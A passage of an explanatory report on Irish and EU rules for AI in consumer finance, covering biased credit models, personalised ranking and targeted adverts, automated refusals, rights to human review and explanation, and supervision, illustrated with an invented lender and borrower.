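From these records, the model calculates that north-side applicants had a 76% chance of approval and south-side applicants a 44% chance. If the lender sets it to approve anyone with a chance above 50%, it will approve every north-side applicant and refuse every south-side applicant. Loans would then go to 90% of group A and 10% of group B, a wider gap than the staff's own bias produced. The model's data didn't include anyone's group, but the address served as a proxy, meaning a piece of data that stands in for another.

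Deleting the address might not be enough, because other data, such as where people shop, can reveal much the same information. Training the model on who repaid their loans would be better than training it on whom the staff approved. But a lender only learns about repayment from people it lent to, so this lender has 800 repayment records for group A and 400 for group B. Insurers have a further difficulty, because an address may be both a proxy for a group and a genuine guide to the risk of flooding or burglary.

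Kincaid said in 2024 that bias could come from data as well as algorithms, and that the resulting discrimination might be difficult to identify and monitor. A supervisor who read the list of inputs to the lender's model would not find group membership among them. She would have to compare the outcomes for the two groups, but the lender may not have recorded who belongs to each group.

The Central Bank's optimism still has some basis. A loan officer may treat two identical applications differently because he is tired or dislikes a surname, while a fixed model gives them the same answer. The lender can also rerun thousands of applications through the model with only the address changed, which it can't do with a loan officer. AI can make bias easier to find if someone runs the test. Kincaid cited no measured case of bias at an Irish lender, and neither did the Central Bank in the paper's discussion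 of AI. The invented lender shows how the harm can arise, but not how often.

### Offers made for reasons the customer cannot see

People often give information about themselves to internet companies without realising it, and the companies can sell it to financial firms. The Central Bank of Ireland worried that a person might then assume the product advertised to her was the most suitable, when it might be the most expensive one the firm thought would interest her. It also worried that lenders could use online tracking to tempt people into loans they can take out within minutes.

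One remedy is to tell people what the firm is doing. The Central Bank supported this by citing a European Commission experiment in which participants were significantly more likely to buy personalised products after seeing both targeted adverts and search results ordered to suit them. The combined effect disappeared when the researchers told participants about the personalisation.

The Central Bank's footnotes cite a 2019 Commission study of how firms sell financial products online. According to Banco de Portugal, Portugal's central bank, that study involved behavioural experiments and a survey of 8,451 consumers. But the Central Bank's description of the experiment closely matches the Commission's 2018 study of online shopping, including the wording of the definition of personalised ranking. The experiment was therefore probably not about financial products, and people may react differently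 to a notice about a mortgage than to one about shoes.

The European Commission's experiment, published in 2018, took place in eight countries in mid-2017. Participants used a simulated search website, where the researchers told them about their supposed earlier searches and asked them to buy one of eight products. The website showed them higher or lower prices, personalised search results or targeted adverts, and some versions disclosed the personalisation more clearly than others. Clearer disclosure raised the share of people who recognised a personalised ranking from 29% to 40%, but made little difference to the share who recognised personalised prices or targeted adverts.

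Even with clearer notices, 60% of participants did not recognise a personalised ranking. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosure removed the effect on purchases, unless the effect was small to begin with or the notices made people warier in general. The Commission's list of key findings does not give the size of the effect. London Economics (2018), which worked on the study with Deloitte and Ipsos, said only that people "may be more likely" to buy when a website targets both its adverts and its offers.

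Disclosing that an advert is targeted can even help the seller. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* describes an Ohio State University experiment, apparently one that the Central Bank also cited, in which 188 students saw an advert for a "sophisticated" restaurant. Students who were told that the advert was based on their browsing rated their likelihood of buying at 4.18 out of 7, compared with 3.39 for those who believed it was based on their age and gender. The first group may have felt flattered by the suggestion that they were sophisticated. The study was small and concerned a restaurant deal, but a "chosen for you" notice could work in the same way for a premium credit card.

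Firms can also use personal data for the customer's benefit. Bank of Ireland, a commercial bank, said in October 2026 that a generative AI tool had identified €55 million in potential tax refunds for customers since April, according to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland ‘accelerating’ AI’s role in fraud detection and financial guidance* (2026). The figure is the bank's own and counts potential refunds rather than money paid to customers. It shows that a large Irish bank already uses AI in dealing with its customers' finances, but not whether other uses have harmed them.

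In its discussion paper, the Central Bank asked whether targeted advertising could become so personal that the firm should have to consider whether the product suits the customer. *Hyperpersonalisation*, a 2025 report by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM), calls for firms to have more clarity about when personalisation counts as advice. The AFM also plans to examine how it can supervise online services that differ from one customer to the next. A supervisor who opens a lender's website sees only one version of it, and would need the lender's records to learn what everyone else saw.

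## What must a firm using AI do under the revised Code and related laws?

The Revised Code requires a financial firm that sells through a website or app to document and test the algorithms it uses there, and to design them to produce consistent results for consumers. These duties apply whether the algorithm is a short calculation or an AI model. Data protection law gives further rights to some people who are refused loans. Since mid-2026, people buying financial services online have been able to ask to deal with a human. The EU AI Act has the most detailed duties for AI in lending, but they do not apply until December 2027.

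### The rules for websites and apps

The digital rules are Regulations 38 to 43 of S.I. No. 81, which appear in *Part 2* of the Central Bank of Ireland's online edition of the Code. They cover firms that use a digital platform to provide a consumer with a financial service. The regulations define a digital platform as an online system, website or app through which consumers can conclude contracts for financial services.

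| Regulation | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| 38(a) and (b) | Design the platform so that people can use it easily without specialist knowledge, and test that they can |
| 38(c) | Design algorithms to produce objective and consistent outcomes, document them properly and test them |
| 38(d) | Give the consumer enough opportunity to consider the service before concluding a contract |
| 39 | Avoid preselected options indicating that the consumer has read or understood information |
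| 40 and 41 | Give step-by-step guidance and say where to get help, displaying both prominently at all times |
| 42 | Give 15 working days' notice before withdrawing access to a system that is the only source of required information |
| 43 | Remind the consumer of any cooling-off period three to seven working days before it ends |

Regulation 38(c) matters most for AI, though it refers only to "computer programmes or algorithms". The regulations do not define "objective" or "consistent", and a model can discriminate consistently. For example, the invented lender whose model refused every applicant from the south side of town gave the same answer to everyone with the same address. A supervisor could argue that the model was not objective because it copied the prejudices of the lender's staff, and the lender could reply that it had applied one rule to everybody.

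The Standards for Business in S.I. No. 80, which Makhlouf signed on 19 March 2025, add broader duties. Regulation 6(a) requires a firm to operate "without bias". The Central Bank of Ireland placed these words under honesty and integrity, beside conflicts of interest, so they may mean only that a firm must not let its own interests distort how it treats people, and not that biased models are banned. Regulation 8(h) forbids a firm from unreasonably preventing access to its services, subject to its legitimate commercial aims.

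A refused applicant may have a stronger argument under Ireland's Equal Status Acts, which ban discrimination in services, including credit, on grounds such as race, disability and membership of the Traveller community. The ban also covers rules that appear neutral but put one of these groups at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm can justify them.

Regulation 5(d) of the Standards bans firms from unfairly exploiting customers' habits or biases through the way they have "designed" their services. The Central Bank of Ireland's *General Guidance on the Consumer Protection Code* (2025) applies the ban to "digital engagement practices", which it describes as including features that influence people unintentionally. This makes it harder for a lender to argue that nobody designed its model to exploit anyone and that the model only learned from sales data which screens sold the most loans.

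### Which firms fall outside?

The two sets of regulations have different exclusions, and the Central Bank of Ireland applies only parts of S.I. No. 81 to some kinds of business.

| Business | Standards for Business (S.I. No. 80) | Digital rules (S.I. No. 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loans, mortgages and insurance | Yes | Yes |
| Payments and electronic money | Yes | Yes |
| Crypto-asset services under EU rules | Yes | Yes |
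| High-cost credit | Yes | No |
| Credit unions | Only when selling insurance as intermediaries | Only when selling insurance as intermediaries |
| Crowdfunding | No | No |
| MiFID investment services | No | No |
| Reinsurance | No | No |

Regulation 6 of S.I. No. 81 lists the rules that apply to high-cost credit lenders and, surprisingly, omits the digital chapter. Regulation 38(c) therefore does not protect the borrowers who pay the highest interest if an algorithm decides whether they get a loan. These lenders must still meet the Standards for Business and follow their own chapter of rules on matters such as lending policy and advertising.

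Some smaller intermediaries are exempt from the MiFID rules, so the MiFID exclusion does not apply to them and they remain under the Code. An exclusion from the Code does not exempt a firm from data protection law or the AI Act.

### What the consultation changed

The Central Bank of Ireland's draft *Conduct of Business Regulations* (2024) proposed two rules that were not adopted in that form. One would have required firms offering more than three products to let consumers filter them on screen. The other would have required a "pause statement" warning consumers that they were about to enter a contract.

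Several industry bodies and one firm objected that the Code should make buying online simpler rather than slower. They said that compulsory pauses would frustrate customers and repeated warnings might make people distrust financial services. They also thought filters were needed only where a firm offered many products.

The Central Bank of Ireland accepted much of this and decided to focus pauses on cases where the speed and ease of the transaction create a high risk that people will buy something unsuitable. One example is Buy Now Pay Later, which splits a price into instalments and may be offered at checkout to a shopper who had not planned to borrow. Its guidance gives a second example, insurance offered as an extra with a new phone or a flight. An extra warning may only annoy someone who has gone online to renew their car insurance.

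The feedback statement describes this as a narrower "requirement", but Regulation 38 does not mention pauses. Regulation 38(d) gives every online customer an opportunity to consider, and the guidance explains when a firm should provide it through a pause. The legal duty is therefore wider and vaguer than the old proposal. If a Buy Now Pay Later company left out the warning, the Central Bank would have to show that its customers had too little opportunity to think.

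The Central Bank's evidence is more direct for clear information at the checkout than for delay. A nationally representative survey in 2023 found that people had a poor understanding of Buy Now Pay Later. Further research found that short, prominent statements of the main risks on the payment page helped people make informed choices, including people who might be in vulnerable circumstances. The guidance shows how a firm can display these risks without unduly slowing the purchase.

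The Central Bank dropped a compulsory rule on filtering and made filtering a recommendation instead. Its guidance suggests, for example, letting people sort personal loans by interest rate or length. It cites a 2015 study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that without filters people tended to choose products at the top of the page, even when these did not match their needs. This finding is a good argument for the compulsory rule. It also means that a firm that offers no filter has considerable influence over what its customers buy.

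The Central Bank also made the testing rules less prescriptive about timing, according to William Fry's *The Consumer Protection Code is Modernised*. This flexibility suits a stable website, but a lender may retrain an AI model every month on new data. The safest reading of Regulation 38(c) is that a retrained model is a new algorithm and needs a new test, since last month's results may no longer apply.

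The digital rules have hardly changed since. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Central Bank (Supervision and Enforcement) Act 2013 (Section 48) (Consumer Protection) (Amendment)* (2026), which Makhlouf signed the day after the Revised Code took effect, affects them only by no longer counting Good Friday as a working day.

### Generative AI and the EU AI Act

A few respondents asked whether the digital rules allowed for generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The Central Bank of Ireland replied that a digital platform is a channel for dealing with customers, and that a firm may use AI within it, including generative AI, to carry out or support its work. It said the Code is not meant to replicate the AI Act, and that guidance on applying the Act would follow during 2025 and 2026.

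A chatbot in a banking app is therefore subject to Regulation 38(c), and the bank has to consider whether customers who ask the same question in different words get the same substantive answer. The rule is less clear for software that customers don't see. It covers algorithms "used by or within" the platform, which should include a credit model that a lender's website runs before it displays an answer. It probably does not cover the same model when staff use it to decide a telephone application.

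The AI Act regulates AI according to how it is used. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also includes systems for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list, so the high-risk duties will not apply to the two markets where the Central Bank found price walking.

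For a credit model, the Act requires the developer to manage risks, examine the training data for possible bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The lender must assign competent people to oversee the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it, and tell applicants about its use. A lender that built the model itself has both sets of duties.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Central Bank had a sensible reason not to copy the Act, since two versions of the same duty would confuse firms. But because of the postponement, the Revised Code will have applied for more than twenty months before lenders must meet the Act's requirements on biased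 data and human oversight.

### An online loan: the ranking

Suppose that in October 2026 Niamh visits a lender's website to borrow €6,000 for a car. The lender offers her a three-year loan at 9% interest, which would cost about €191 a month, and a five-year loan at 12%, which would cost about €133 a month. Over the full term, she would pay about €2,010 in interest on the five-year loan, compared with €870 on the three-year loan. The lender's model predicts that she will take whichever loan appears first, so it puts the five-year loan at the top.

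Regulation 5(d) of the Standards is the best argument against this ranking, because the lender is using Niamh's habit of choosing the first offer to sell her a loan that costs €1,140 more. The model ranked the offers only by what she was likely to click on, without using her budget, so the lender would not have a good defence in saying that some people need the lower monthly payment. Under Regulation 38(c), the lender must also have documented and tested the model, so there should be a record of what it was built to achieve.

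A more specific rule in the Code, Regulation 17, requires any options a firm offers a consumer to be the most suitable ones it has. This rule does not help Niamh, because Regulation 4 exempts loans under the European Communities (Consumer Credit Agreements) Regulations 2010, which cover most personal loans between €200 and €75,000.

New distance-selling rules may fill part of the gap. Matheson's *Ireland’s new distance financial services rules* explains that under regulations signed on 30 June 2026, firms must tell online customers the main factors used to rank offers, and whether they used automated decision-making to personalise the price. Firms must not design websites that deceive or manipulate people. Matheson advises firms to check which of their products fall under existing sector-specific rules instead. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rules on consumer credit and distance marketing* expected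 the distance-selling rules to govern online consumer loans until new credit rules took effect in November.

The AI Act's high-risk duties would probably not apply to the ranking even after December 2027, because predicting what Niamh will click on is different from assessing whether she can repay. Data protection law requires the lender to have a lawful basis for using her data and to tell her how it uses the data. But its rule on automated decisions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the order of two loans on a page is unlikely to have such effects. None of these laws expressly requires the lender to show the cheaper loan first.

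### The refusal

Niamh scrolls down and applies for the three-year loan. The lender's model refuses her within seconds.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions like this when they are based solely on automated processing, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate such decisions where this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, where the law authorises it, or where the applicant has given explicit consent. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

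A lender cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit agency's automated score can count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Standards for Business also require a firm to manage its outsourced activities effectively, so a lender that buys a model must still supervise it.

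Under the Code, the lender must again be able to show that it documented and tested the model. If it finds that the model misread Niamh's income, it must also correct the same error for other applicants. The Code does not entitle her to a loan, and Regulation 38 does not require the lender to compare refusal rates between groups of applicants.

### Can she speak to a person?

Regulation 41 of the Code requires the lender to say where Niamh can get help, but does not require that a human provide it. The distance-selling rules, as Matheson describes them, do require a firm to provide human intervention if a consumer using its online interface requests it before she is bound by a contract or, in justified cases, afterwards.

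This right is part of the rules on explaining a product. It should let Niamh ask a person what happens if she misses a payment, but it does not clearly oblige that person to reconsider the lender's refusal. She needs Article 22 to have the refusal reconsidered, and she can use it only if the lender made the decision solely by automated means.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, goes further. According to the law firm Ogier, lenders that use automated processing to assess creditworthiness must tell consumers about their right to request human intervention. They must also leave sensitive personal data, such as health data, out of the assessment and avoid relying too much on sources such as social media.

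Human intervention under the directive includes an explanation of the assessment and a review of the lending decision. It applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision. A consumer normally relies on a directive against a private company through the national law that implements it, so an Irish borrower's exact rights depend on Ireland's legislation. That legislation also affects the Code, because the exemption in Regulation 4 is defined by reference to the 2010 rules, which implement the old directive.

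### Can she find out why?

According to a 2022 statement in the Oireachtas, the 2012 Code already required lenders to give reasons when they refused credit, though mortgages had separate rules. The Revised Code keeps this duty in Regulation 135 (Central Bank of Ireland, *Part 3*). A lender that refuses an individual's formal application must give its reasons, and must put them in writing within ten working days if the applicant asks.

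But Regulation 4 also excludes loans under the 2010 rules from Regulation 135, so Niamh cannot rely on it for her €6,000 loan. Under the 2010 rules, a lender that refuses someone because of a database search must tell her the result, which is useful if her credit record contains a mistake but does not show how a model weighed her income against her rent. In October 2026, a shopper who is refused an interest-free Buy Now Pay Later plan may have a better right to reasons than Niamh, because interest-free credit generally falls outside the 2010 rules.

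A consumer's best route to an explanation is the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to a fully automated decision can require the firm to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation, so a mathematical formula is not enough.

If a loan officer had read the model's score, considered Niamh's bank statements and refused her himself, the decision would not have been solely automated. She would probably lose her rights under Article 22 and the explanation that goes with them. She could still ask for a copy of her personal data. She could also argue that the lender's reasons were "relevant information" that it had to give her under Regulation 8(a) of the Standards, but relying on that argument is much less certain than having a right to reasons. For loans made before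 the new credit directive took effect, the lack of a clear right to reasons when a person makes the decision is the largest gap in the rules.

Article 86 of the AI Act will also give people a right to a clear explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, even if the decision was not fully automated. Niamh probably cannot use this right before December 2027, because it depends on the Act's high-risk categories.

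But she can complain at once. The Code's definition of a complaint includes a grievance about a firm's refusal to provide a service, and the complaints rules do apply to loans covered by the 2010 rules. If the lender does not resolve her complaint, she can take it to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman.

### Who checks the lender?

Niamh's loan application could concern the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC) as well as the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission. Breaking the distance-selling rules is a criminal offence, which the CCPC can prosecute, as can the Central Bank where appropriate. Under the AI Act, financial supervisors will generally also be responsible for checking the high-risk systems that financial firms use.

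Supervisors can ask for the test results behind the order of Niamh's two loans, rather than relying on what they can see on the lender's website. Regulation 13 of the Standards requires a firm to hand over records when legally obliged to, forbids it from hiding or destroying them, and requires it to tell the Central Bank promptly if it suspects that it has broken the rules. The usefulness of the test results will depend on what the lender chose to measure, because Regulation 38(c) requires a test for objective and consistent outcomes but does not specify how to carry it out.
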